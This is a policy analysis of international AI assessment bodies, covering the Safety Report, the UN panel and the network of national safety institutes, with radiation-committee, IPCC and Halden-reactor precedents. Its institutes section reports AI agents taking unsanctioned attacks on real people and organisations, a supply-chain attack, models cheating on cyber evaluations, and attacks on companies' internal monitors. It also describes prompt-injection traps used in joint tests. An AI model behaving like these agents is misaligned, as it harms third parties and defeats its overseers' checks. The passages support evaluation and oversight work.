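Dividing the work more deliberately looks better than merging the reports or leaving them uncoordinated. The Safety Report could supply the technical assessment, with updates timed for the UN panel's drafting. The panel could add evidence from countries and languages that the Safety Report covers thinly, and take the result to all UN members. It already relies on the Safety Report for much of its material on risk, so this would mostly make an existing practice explicit. The IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that national institutes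 could also contribute, by offering technical expertise and faster procedures to both efforts and benefiting from their legitimacy in return.

Neither offers a neutral account of policy options, though one would be useful. At a session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Safety Report and a former White House science official, discussed the gap between scientific findings and legislation. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), they suggested that scientists could describe the available policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. The experts who met at the OECD in 2024 had wanted reports on the science to be clearly separate from reports on policy. A separate paper on options would keep that separation, and the OECD is well placed to write one.

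### The next edition

The report's future seems largely unsettled. When the first full edition came out, Britain had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio was to remain chair for 2025. The second edition appeared under much the same arrangement, and there is no sign that governments have since agreed on a permanent host, a multi-year budget or a date for a third edition.

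Bengio told the New Delhi session that he was committed to supporting such reports. This is encouraging, but his promise is personal and does not fund a secretariat. Britain has moved the series from its government website to a separate one and said future reports would appear there, so it evidently expected the work to continue. A future British government could still end its support without asking anyone, and the other 28 countries have no agreed way to take over.

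Funding the report should be easier than finding a host that enough governments trust. The OECD has the staff and experience, but China is not a member and might object to publishing the report under the OECD's name. The UN panel's mandate would permit this kind of synthesis, but a merger would have drawbacks. Governments may well leave the report with AISI because no alternative satisfies all of them.

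The division of work currently depends on Bengio's two roles. He knows what each group is writing, but this coordination will end when he leaves. Relying on him also means that a dispute over his judgement, or over his public call for licensing frontier AI, could damage both reports, even though neither recommends policy.

Bengio has much more power over the Safety Report, where he has the final say, than on the UN panel, where he is one of two elected co-chairs and the other members can outvote him. He has urged governments to fund safety research outside the large companies, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that does such research. The Safety Report prints that affiliation beside his name, so readers can take it into account. If the participating countries chose a different chair for the third edition under a published rule, the two assessments would be more independent of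 each other. Bengio could stay on as an adviser, but the secretariat would have to coordinate with the UN panel without relying on a shared chair.

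## The network of national AI safety institutes

AISI provides most of the Safety Report's secretariat, but summarising research is only a small part of its work. AISI and the other national AI safety institutes employ engineers, have computing power and have agreements with developers for access to some models. The UN panel and GPAI have none of these. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes in an international network, an obvious candidate to run experiments for the UN or the OECD.

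### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for advanced AI and no power to regulate it. They mainly test AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The EU's AI Office does similar work but also regulates the European market, so developers might be warier of what they share with it.

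Araujo and colleagues also compared the institutes' funding as it stood in October 2024:

| Institute | Funding |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Canada | C$50 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |

The American institute then had around a dozen staff, while AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It has probably grown a good deal since, judging by how much it publishes. Even the old British figure, spread evenly over seven years, is about £14 million a year, more than ten times what GPAI would collect if all 46 member countries paid its flat fee. The American figure looks small for the country where most of the leading developers are based.

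The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists projects that go well beyond synthesis. In July 2026, AISI described how its staff had attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models, which nobody could do through a public product. In October it published original research on filtering dangerous material out of the training data of protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training by someone else. This qualifies Casper and Mindermann's claim that filtering is the hardest safeguard to remove from a downloadable model, at least for biological models.

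AISI also helps fund research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, a coalition it belongs to. By February 2026 the coalition had raised £27 million, roughly three times the American institute's whole budget for 2024/2025, and had chosen 60 projects.

Developers cooperate with AISI by agreement. AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as "voluntary collaborations", and it has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and started a partnership with Microsoft. Araujo and colleagues noted that critics worried such close relations with industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. AISI does publish unwelcome findings. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and two months later OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test. This case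 is mildly reassuring, but a developer with more to lose might behave differently.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's Zero Energy test depended on this kind of cooperation. The simulated network was meant to resemble a reasonably careful company's network. AISI says the designers worked out the likely threats and put the design through a security review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the network every time, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

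Access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release gave the British government some warning. Disabling the model's cyber safeguards mattered for the measurement, because when a model refuses to attack a network, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. A testing body with access only to the public product would mostly have measured how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

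Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A good security team might notice an intruder within five hours, so the test does not show how often the model would succeed against a defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported. That seems right, since many companies have nobody watching their networks at night. The test also covered only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare developers.

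Running such tests is itself dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people will install. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations, but acknowledged in October that work remained.

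Those disclosures matter for any proposal to have an international organisation take on testing, which carries risks that literature reviews do not. AISI is part of a British ministry, so the British government is clearly answerable for its mistakes. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a company that one of them accidentally attacked could find it hard to get compensation.

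### From San Francisco to Seoul

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after governments announced their intention to form it at a summit in Seoul. Its founding members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world".

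They planned to work together on four things:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, including joint tests
- shared ways of interpreting test results
- help for countries in all regions to take part

The members promised very little in the statement. They wrote "we plan" throughout, and each of the four items contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement is barely a page long and has no rules on money, staff, voting or admitting new members.

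In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. The trade publication MLex noted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

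The new name does not necessarily mean less safety research, since most of testers' safety work is measurement. The subjects the network chooses are better evidence of its priorities than its name. In February 2026 it published areas of agreement and open questions on automated evaluations, which the US standards agency NIST also announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

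The guide is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade, often with a second AI model as the judge. It advises them to decide exactly what they want to measure, check whether models have already seen the questions, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample. The advice is sound, and following it would probably save a new testing company some money.

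But the guide leaves out most of the work that matters for severe risks. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and experiments on whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also excludes building new tests. Zero Energy was a new test of agents, so AISI could have found only general help in its own network's guide. The members plan to work on testing agents next.

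In New Delhi in February, Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, gave a reason for starting with outside evaluators. According to Digital Watch, he hoped for a wide range of independent testers, comparable to the auditors who check companies' accounts. A network that trains such testers could be very useful, but its work would differ from that of a research laboratory.

### Two joint tests

The network's most practical work has been its joint testing exercises. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one in which institutes examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Every member except the United States took part.

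*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). An AI judge graded the answers, and then people who knew each language checked them.

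The models' safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Human checkers were still needed, particularly for such mixed answers.

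Such small differences are hard to interpret. A lower score in Farsi could come from the model, from an awkward translation or from the one or two people who graded the answers. Some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues based their main results on a single run per language and did not say which model had which score. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on different computer set-ups, a sensible check that should have covered more languages.

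The same nine members took part in the next exercise, which tested agents. The European Commission announced the results when the network met in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stated in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they were mainly interested in how to test agents and only secondarily in how the models scored.

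To test agents for fraud and data leaks, the teams assembled 158 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a set of draft posts, one of which contained a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money or data could move. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

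Their scoring rules show how hard it is to turn an agent's behaviour into a number. On some of the innocent tasks, an agent failed if it leaked the password, refused to help or could not operate the tools, so an unhelpful or incapable agent could get the same mark as a dangerous one. Seah and colleagues recorded the reason for each failure, which helps, but anyone who compares only the pass rates of two agents could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which is safer.

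Translating a question is fairly easy, but an agent's tools consist of computer code. The institutes also had to agree on which parts of that code a programmer in Japan or Kenya would really write in the local language, a problem that chatbot testers do not have.

The Korean and Singaporean institutes later ran a smaller joint test of whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office work when nobody is trying to trick them (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). Each institute built its own testing system and used it on the same 12 tasks. This is a good way to find out whether a result depends on who does the testing, and having only two participants makes it much easier to organise.

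Unequal funding also makes the institutes' results harder to compare. AISI has found that agents can do harder tasks when they are allowed to use more computing, so the limit that testers set changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A well-funded institute and a poor one could therefore test the same model honestly and report different abilities. The network's guide advises evaluators always to grade answers in the same way but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they want to find the best a model can do. It does not address whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, which is a pressing question for a network that includes both Britain and Kenya.

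Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that evaluators who gain access to companies still have to produce useful results. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so even an institute with excellent access has to work out whether a high score reflects capability or cheating.

### A forum without a budget

The network has no treaty, common budget or laboratory, largely because of its membership. Its members are institutes and government offices, which cannot bind their states or freely spend national money. Their mandates also differ, since the EU's office enforces a law and the British and American institutes do not. A shared laboratory would also require developers to trust ten governments at once. The institutes have avoided these difficulties by keeping staff, computers and model access under national control.

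This arrangement lets each institute move quickly on its own. AISI, for example, could test GPT-6.2 Astra without first asking other members such as Kenya or Canada. Collective work is much slower. The members needed 20 months after their launch to complete a guide to the simplest kind of test. In roughly the same period, AISI went from testing OpenAI's o1 to testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, and Sol's successors, which succeeded.

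The members protect secrets mostly by not sharing them with the whole group. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. By the end of that year they had together tested o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Britain has since agreed to share research findings with Australia and issued a joint statement with Germany, which has no separate seat in the network. None of the projects involving all ten members seems to have used an unreleased model. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold the details of weapons-related tests and jailbreaks. This is a reasonable rule for publication, but it does not settle how much of a British test Canada may see.

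The network may be more durable than its lack of binding commitments suggests. Any member can leave, or stay and do nothing, without breaking a promise, yet in July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its launch, despite a change of government in Washington. A treaty organisation with assessed contributions would have required the new administration to pay, and it could have refused. However, nobody can plan a three-year experiment around the network, because no member has committed to anything for that long.

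### Early access, the United States and China

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change fitted the administration's wider dislike of international AI governance, which also led it to oppose the members of the UN panel. But the United States stayed in the network, and the July 2026 guide builds on a document by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The administration evidently finds technical work on measurement easier to accept than a UN assessment of risks.

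American cooperation has been selective. CAISI's predecessor did not take part in the two joint exercises on languages and agents, but in July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. American officials have an obvious interest in how Chinese models' cyber abilities compare with those of American models, and less interest in how a model such as Gemma 2 behaves in Telugu.

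The 2024 tests of Claude and o1 gave both governments access to American models before their public release. Governments can also compel developers rather than rely on goodwill, as the United States did in 2026 when it temporarily forced two Anthropic models off the market. Developers that saw this have good reason to let American officials examine their models early. But early access serves the government that obtains it. The network's members have no agreement that would oblige the United States to share what it learns, and a developer that shows a model to its own government has not consented to show it to nine others.

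China is not one of the network's ten members. In 2024 several Chinese organisations formed a Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether it had started any work of its own. Chinese institutions launched another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

China's absence from the network matters less for models that anyone can download. AISI tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without needing China's cooperation, and found them four to seven months behind the closed frontier models on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Australia ran the network's independent test in Mandarin. But the institutes have no comparable way to examine Chinese models before release, or to learn about incidents inside Chinese companies. Chinese officials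 may also regard an Anglo-American test of a Chinese model's hacking ability as closer to intelligence work than to science.

### A research arm for the UN or the OECD

The most ambitious plan for the network would make it independent of both organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty requiring close oversight of developers who train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. A network of institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' information security and management. It could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

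Giving the network power to approve or halt AI models would turn a forum into a regulator of the world's largest technology companies, and it would require the United States and China to agree. Scholefield and colleagues also quote AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The network could still halt a model after an alarming result, but it would have much less basis for approving one after a good result.

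Nobody seems to have worked out a formal link between the network and the UN or the OECD in comparable detail. The closest proposals, from IAPS and from the Carnegie and Oxford researchers, would have the institutes help with synthesis, not experiments.

The OECD would be the easier partner. All of the network's ten members except Kenya already belong to GPAI. The OECD could give the network a small permanent secretariat, which would relieve Britain of the job of coordinator. It could also manage a fund so that poorer institutes could run the same tests as richer ones, with the same computing limits. This would not give the OECD much of a research arm, because the engineers would still work for national ministries and OpenAI's agreement would still be with AISI.

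The UN would have more trouble using the network's evidence. Most of its members have no institute in the network, and the American government, which dislikes the UN's role in AI, would supply some of the most important evidence. The British and American authorities would also decide which results the UN could see, and delegates who worry about companies assessing their own work might not be much happier with that arrangement.

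A looser arrangement could still help. The UN panel could publish the questions it cannot answer from existing research, and institutes could volunteer to investigate them and publish the results that are safe to release. The panel could then assess those results within its mandate, because they would already be published. Safeguards in less common languages would be a good first subject. The panel has already written about the problem, the institutes have a method and translated prompts, and the tests can use models that anyone can download.

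## Scientific panels inside the UN: atomic radiation and climate

The UN system has at least twice given a dangerous subject to a scientific panel without founding a new organisation for it. In 1955 the General Assembly created a committee on atomic radiation, and in 1988 two existing UN bodies set up a panel on climate change. Both still exist, and both have always relied on research that others carried out and paid for. The radiation committee's early years are arguably closer to the situation in AI, because a few rival powers produced the hazard and kept much of what they knew about it secret.

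### Why rival nuclear powers accepted a radiation committee

In March 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and several of its crew needed hospital treatment. The public learned from the accident that fallout, the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion, could harm people far from a test site. In February 1955 the US government published a long report on the effects of large nuclear explosions, but it did little to calm the public.

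In June 1955 President Eisenhower approved an interagency group's view that a moratorium on hydrogen-bomb tests would be against the American national interest, except as part of a disarmament agreement with safeguards. The same month, the United States proposed that the UN pool the world's knowledge of how radiation affects health. A study would respond to public fears without restricting the weapons programme. The Soviet Union was calling for an end to tests and could hope that the findings would help its case, so the two countries had nearly opposite reasons to support the same committee.

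India had also proposed an international commission on radiation. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 28 November 1955 vol 546 cc167-8W* (1955), a record of the British parliament, Britain co-sponsored the resolution that succeeded, and the Assembly's political committee adopted it unanimously on 7 November. The full Assembly adopted it on 3 December, creating the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (the radiation committee).

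The job of the UN's atomic radiation committee was to "receive, collate, evaluate and publish" information. It could not inspect a test site, demand a sample or tell a government to stop testing, so no nuclear power gave up anything by joining. Fifteen states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, each appointed a scientist. These scientists represented their governments, whereas members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity.

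### What states supplied and what the committee found

Governments sent the committee measurements of environmental radiation and the results of studies on living things. According to a UN General Assembly record of the debate, one delegate had objected that the draft would prevent members from looking at information from outside the UN's member states, although any useful scheme had to be worldwide. The final resolution also allowed data from states that belonged only to the UN's specialised agencies.

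The committee had no laboratories. National laboratories and weather services collected rain, soil, milk and human bone at their governments' expense. The committee could recommend common methods for taking and measuring samples. Without them, readings from different countries are hard to compare. The United States also planned a six-week course in fallout monitoring at a New York laboratory in 1958, and its diplomats helped publicise it.

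This arrangement worked partly because fallout fell everywhere. A laboratory in Bombay could measure the strontium from Soviet and American bombs in local milk without asking either government. A state that reported false figures risked being contradicted by its neighbours. The committee could estimate most of what it needed even if the nuclear powers kept their weapon designs secret.

The committee first met in New York in March 1956, according to the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006). It approved its first major report unanimously in June 1958. The report covered natural radiation, medical X-rays, industrial uses and fallout. The members found that fallout gave the average person much less radiation than natural sources did. But they could not establish a dose below which radiation was harmless, so they estimated the number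 of leukaemia cases with and without such a threshold. They concluded that any reduction in people's exposure would benefit health.

The Soviet delegation wanted the first report to say that the evidence required an immediate end to testing. The majority refused because it considered this a political question outside the committee's scope. By the second report, in 1962, the Soviet Union and the United States had resumed testing after a pause, with some enormous explosions. The members now wrote that a final end to tests would benefit present and future generations, because nothing else could prevent the harm from worldwide contamination. This was very close to a recommendation, although the committee's mandate had not changed.

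### The 1963 test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An official at the committee's fiftieth anniversary said its early reports had "provided the scientific foundation" for the treaties against atmospheric testing, according to the IAEA, the UN system's nuclear agency.

That gives the committee too much credit. Its reports gave both sides figures that their own scientists had accepted, and the treaty did ban the tests that spread most fallout. But the Cuban missile crisis had also made both leaders more eager for an agreement, and protests against testing had begun before the committee existed. The three powers still tested underground, largely because they could not agree on inspections. France sat on the committee from the start, but refused to sign the treaty and tested in the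 atmosphere until 1974. The committee's findings probably made an agreement easier to defend, but they were not enough to bring in a government that did not want one.

The committee has been cheap to run. The UN's regular budget pays for a secretariat and meetings, while governments pay the scientists they send. As late as 2008 the secretariat had only one professional post, which the committee considered too few. The secretariat has since grown a little, and the committee now has 31 member states, up from 21 at its fiftieth anniversary. The IAEA uses the committee's findings to set safety standards, so the scientists who assess the risk do not have to write the rules.

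The committee also studies accidents, though slowly. Its report on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster came out in 2014. More than 80 scientists worked on it, relying heavily on Japanese data. They estimated radiation doses and health effects and left the causes of the accident to others. The UN's AI panel similarly relied on others for its brief on the Hugging Face breach.

### How the climate panel produces a report

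The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its member governments choose the topics and elect the scientists who lead the work. Three working groups assess the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. They synthesise published studies but do no research of their own. Universities, weather services and space agencies do the research, mostly with public money.

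The IPCC says its current, seventh round of reports has 664 authors, over half of them from developing countries. The panel pays them no salary. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that they volunteer hundreds of hours each. If they averaged 300 hours, they would contribute more than 110 full-time years of work that is not counted in the panel's budget.

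Authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments comment on the second draft, and governments then comment on a final draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors have to answer each comment, and the panel publishes the comments and answers. The process is slow but thorough, and governments can't easily complain afterwards that they weren't consulted.

At the end, government delegates meet for about a week and approve the summary line by line. Delegates propose changes to a sentence projected on a screen, and the chair moves on once nobody objects. Authors attend and can reject wording that their chapters do not support, so governments can remove a true statement much more easily than they can insert a false one. In Berlin in 2014, for instance, governments cut a summary's charts of emissions by country income group. The full report, which governments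 accept as a whole rather than line by line, kept the material.

Governments agree to every line of the summary, so they cannot easily disown it when they negotiate a climate treaty. But this also lets any determined government delay or weaken the summary. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years.

Members have struggled even to decide when the current cycle should end. Many governments in Europe, Africa and the Pacific want all three main reports in 2028, in time for the UN's next review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia lead a group that prefers 2029, arguing that developing countries need more time. A February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over time without settling the dates, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). At an October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, governments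 failed to agree for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

### Who pays for the climate panel

Members' contributions to the panel's trust fund are voluntary. The fund mainly pays for delegates and authors from poorer countries to attend meetings, at a standard CHF 4,000 per journey. Outside the fund, WMO and UNEP provide the two senior posts in the secretariat, and individual governments pay for the technical offices that help each group of authors.

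By mid-2025, the United States had given the IPCC's fund CHF 53.4 million, about a quarter of all the money it had ever received, according to an IPCC budget paper (2025). China had given CHF 285,320 and Saudi Arabia CHF 16,500, while India is not on the list of donors. Larger contributions don't bring extra votes, and the countries holding up the timetable have had little funding to withdraw.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate panel along with dozens of other international bodies. Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) reported that the United States missed the panel's March meeting in Bangkok. About 50 American scientists still work on the panel's reports as authors and reviewers. Inside Climate News put the lost US funding at $2 million a year, and Mike Hulme, a geographer who has studied the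 panel for years, said five or six countries could replace it with less than half a million dollars each.

The US withdrawal worsened an existing shortfall. In 2024, when the United States still paid CHF 1.4 million, the panel already spent more than it received in contributions. The European Union's recorded contribution fell that year from CHF 3.1 million to under CHF 40,000. That drop was larger than the loss of the American money, but it may partly reflect accounting, since the accounts have often recorded a multi-year pledge in the year the donor made it. In 2025 the panel spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million (about $4.4 million at recent exchange rates), less than the minimum Brookings suggested for a new AI body.

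The IPCC (2026) started the year with CHF 14.7 million in reserve and calculated how long it would last under three spending plans:

| Spending plan | Total spending, 2026–2029 | Rise in contributions needed to match it | Reserve if contributions stay at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | CHF 32.9 million | 116% | Gone by the end of 2028 |
| Significant cuts, many meetings online | CHF 26.2 million | 72% | CHF 3.7 million at the end of 2029 |
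| Severe cuts, all meetings online and no translation | CHF 17.4 million | 14% | CHF 12.5 million at the end of 2029 |

The severe cuts would save the panel's finances but disadvantage its poorer members. Before an online session in December 2026, more than 30 African governments warned that power outages, weak internet connections and time differences would make it hard to take part. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to attend, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session.

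By June 2026 the panel had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, its deputy secretary told climate negotiators in a speech reported by PINA, a Pacific news agency. But the immediate crisis that autumn was that the panel lacked permission to spend. The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a budget for 2027, partly because some governments objected to spending plans that favoured a particular publication date. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that the secretariat may not spend the money it already has without an agreed budget. The panel could have had to suspend much of its work in January despite holding millions of francs.

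Governments avoided this on 4 December. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* put the 2027 budget at about CHF 10 million and quoted a French diplomatic source as saying that China had changed its position and helped isolate the opponents. Carbon Brief described the budget as partial, and Jim Skea, the panel's chair, called it a "severe compromise". Members postponed the dispute over dates to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

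Volunteer authors can keep drafting through such a dispute because their universities pay them. But if a similar rule governed an AI laboratory, a few governments could stop its payroll over the date of a report.

### Evidence that belongs to companies

The radiation committee and the climate panel both studied hazards that anyone could measure. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science for many years. University and government scientists could study the same atmosphere and reached similar results, so the climate panel never needed an oil company's permission to do its work.

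If a frontier AI developer keeps an alarming result to itself, outside researchers may be unable to reach the same finding. A UN panel would then have nothing to review on that question, even if it copied the climate panel's review rounds exactly.

Some of the evidence can be collected without the developer's help, much as fallout could be measured independently. Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public, and the victims of an attack have their own records, as Hugging Face did. Scientists could compare this evidence across countries, as the radiation committee compared milk samples. States could also agree to send the UN panel a standard set of results from their national institutes. However, most governments would first have to get the data from a company, often one in another country, whereas in 1955 governments could supply fallout data because their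 own laboratories had collected it.

The older panels also had a large body of public research to draw on. Climate modelling centres in many countries run the same experiments and publish the output, under a programme that WMO and other bodies sponsor. AI safety institutes have made a small start on similar work with their joint tests. An AI panel would benefit more from more funding for independent experiments than from a larger drafting office.

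### Models that change within months

The climate panel's working-group authors were chosen in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline gives them less than three years. Bomzan (2026) calls this schedule unprecedentedly compressed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. AISI's cyber test results changed so quickly in 2026 that an AI summary sent to governments for review in April would have been badly out of date before delegates met to approve it.

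Climate reports also remain useful because the climate's basic physics stays the same. Each report can narrow the estimate of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and most of the earlier evidence still applies. By contrast, a measured success rate for attacks on a chatbot describes one model with one set of safeguards, and the developer may replace both within the year.

Other findings about AI should last longer. The UN panel's account of how training can encourage reward hacking, for example, probably holds for many models. A slow panel could usefully assess such mechanisms and leave the latest scores to national institutes. It would have to keep strictly to this division, since delegates will ask about whichever model is in the news.

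Line-by-line approval does not seem worthwhile for AI at present. It gives governments a shared text to negotiate from, but they are not yet negotiating an AI treaty that would need one. It would also let a government protect its own AI developers by delaying approval of a sentence, a tactic oil exporters have often tried with climate summaries. If states began treaty talks, line-by-line approval might be worth the effort for a short text on findings that change slowly.

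The climate panel's work on methods would transfer more easily to AI. One of its task forces writes the rules that governments use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions, and two more sets are due in 2027. By 2013, Japan had paid nearly CHF 28 million through the trust fund for this task force's support office, so a single committed government can sustain such work for years. For AI, a similar group could define what counts as an incident, or which details a tester must report alongside a score, such as the computing limit and whether safeguards were on. Those rules would stay useful when the models changed, and writing them would not require anyone to reveal secrets.

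## Laboratory research under an existing organisation: the Halden reactor and the cancer agency

Existing organisations have sometimes hosted laboratories, although the radiation committee and the climate panel leave experiments to others. In 1958 several European governments agreed to share a Norwegian nuclear reactor under the forerunner of the OECD, through an agreement that bound only those who signed it. In 1965 the World Health Organization (WHO) created a cancer agency as a semi-autonomous body, meaning one inside a larger organisation with its own governing council, budget or membership. Both arrangements fall between assigning the work to a committee and founding a separate organisation by treaty, as governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. They let willing governments start without persuading all the others to pay.

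### The agreement on the Halden reactor

Norway's atomic energy institute took on the reactor in 1956 as its builder and owner, according to *The Halden Boiling Heavy Water Reactor*. The institute chose a site on the grounds of a wood-processing company outside the town of Halden, and the company agreed to use the steam.

Meanwhile the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which became the OECD in 1961, was looking for nuclear projects that its members could run together. Its Council set up a European Nuclear Energy Agency inside the organisation by its own decision, according to a related treaty published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960). This agency is now the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA).

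On 25 February 1958 the British prime minister told Parliament that governments were still discussing Halden and had decided nothing, as Hansard's *OEEC Atomic Energy Projects* records. They signed the agreement fifteen weeks later, on 11 June. The reactor started up on 29 June 1959, and countries outside Europe began joining the project in 1961, according to *The End of an Era* (2018).

Governments could move this fast mainly because Norway was already building the reactor. They didn't have to choose a site or hire a workforce, so they could concentrate on the research programme and its funding.

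Norway's institute, now called the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), continued to own and run the reactor. The participating countries paid for a joint research programme, which they renewed every three years. IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project* puts Norway's share of the cost at about 35 per cent, while World Nuclear News' *Norwegian, Belgian research centres enhance cooperation* puts it at about 30 per cent. The reactor ran on these renewals for almost six decades, even though three years is a short horizon for a laboratory. Norway's large share probably helped, since other participants could leave without stopping the work.

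Seven countries signed the original agreement. By 2008 the project had 130 participating organisations from 17 countries, some of which regularly sent their own scientists to Halden (NEA, 2008). Many of these organisations were not governments. The clearest example of how companies take part is a sister project on control rooms and human error. The parties to IFE's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2026) include Sweden's radiation regulator, two Swedish nuclear plant operators, a German safety research organisation and the reactor builder Framatome. They also include a Shanghai engineering institute, although China does not belong to the OECD.

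### What Halden produced and why it closed

Researchers at Halden irradiated samples of nuclear fuel and measured how they behaved in normal operation and during sudden changes in conditions. They also studied how radiation and water chemistry together wear down the materials inside a reactor. Plant operators could use the findings to keep fuel in service for longer, and regulators could use them to judge whether that was safe. Around 1980 the project added research on human factors.

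Participants discussed results at two large meetings in each three-year period. Some of the data sets are now available on request to NEA member countries, according to NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*. At the last large meeting, in May 2024, the NEA's director-general predicted that people would refer to the project's database "for decades to come" (NEA, 2024).

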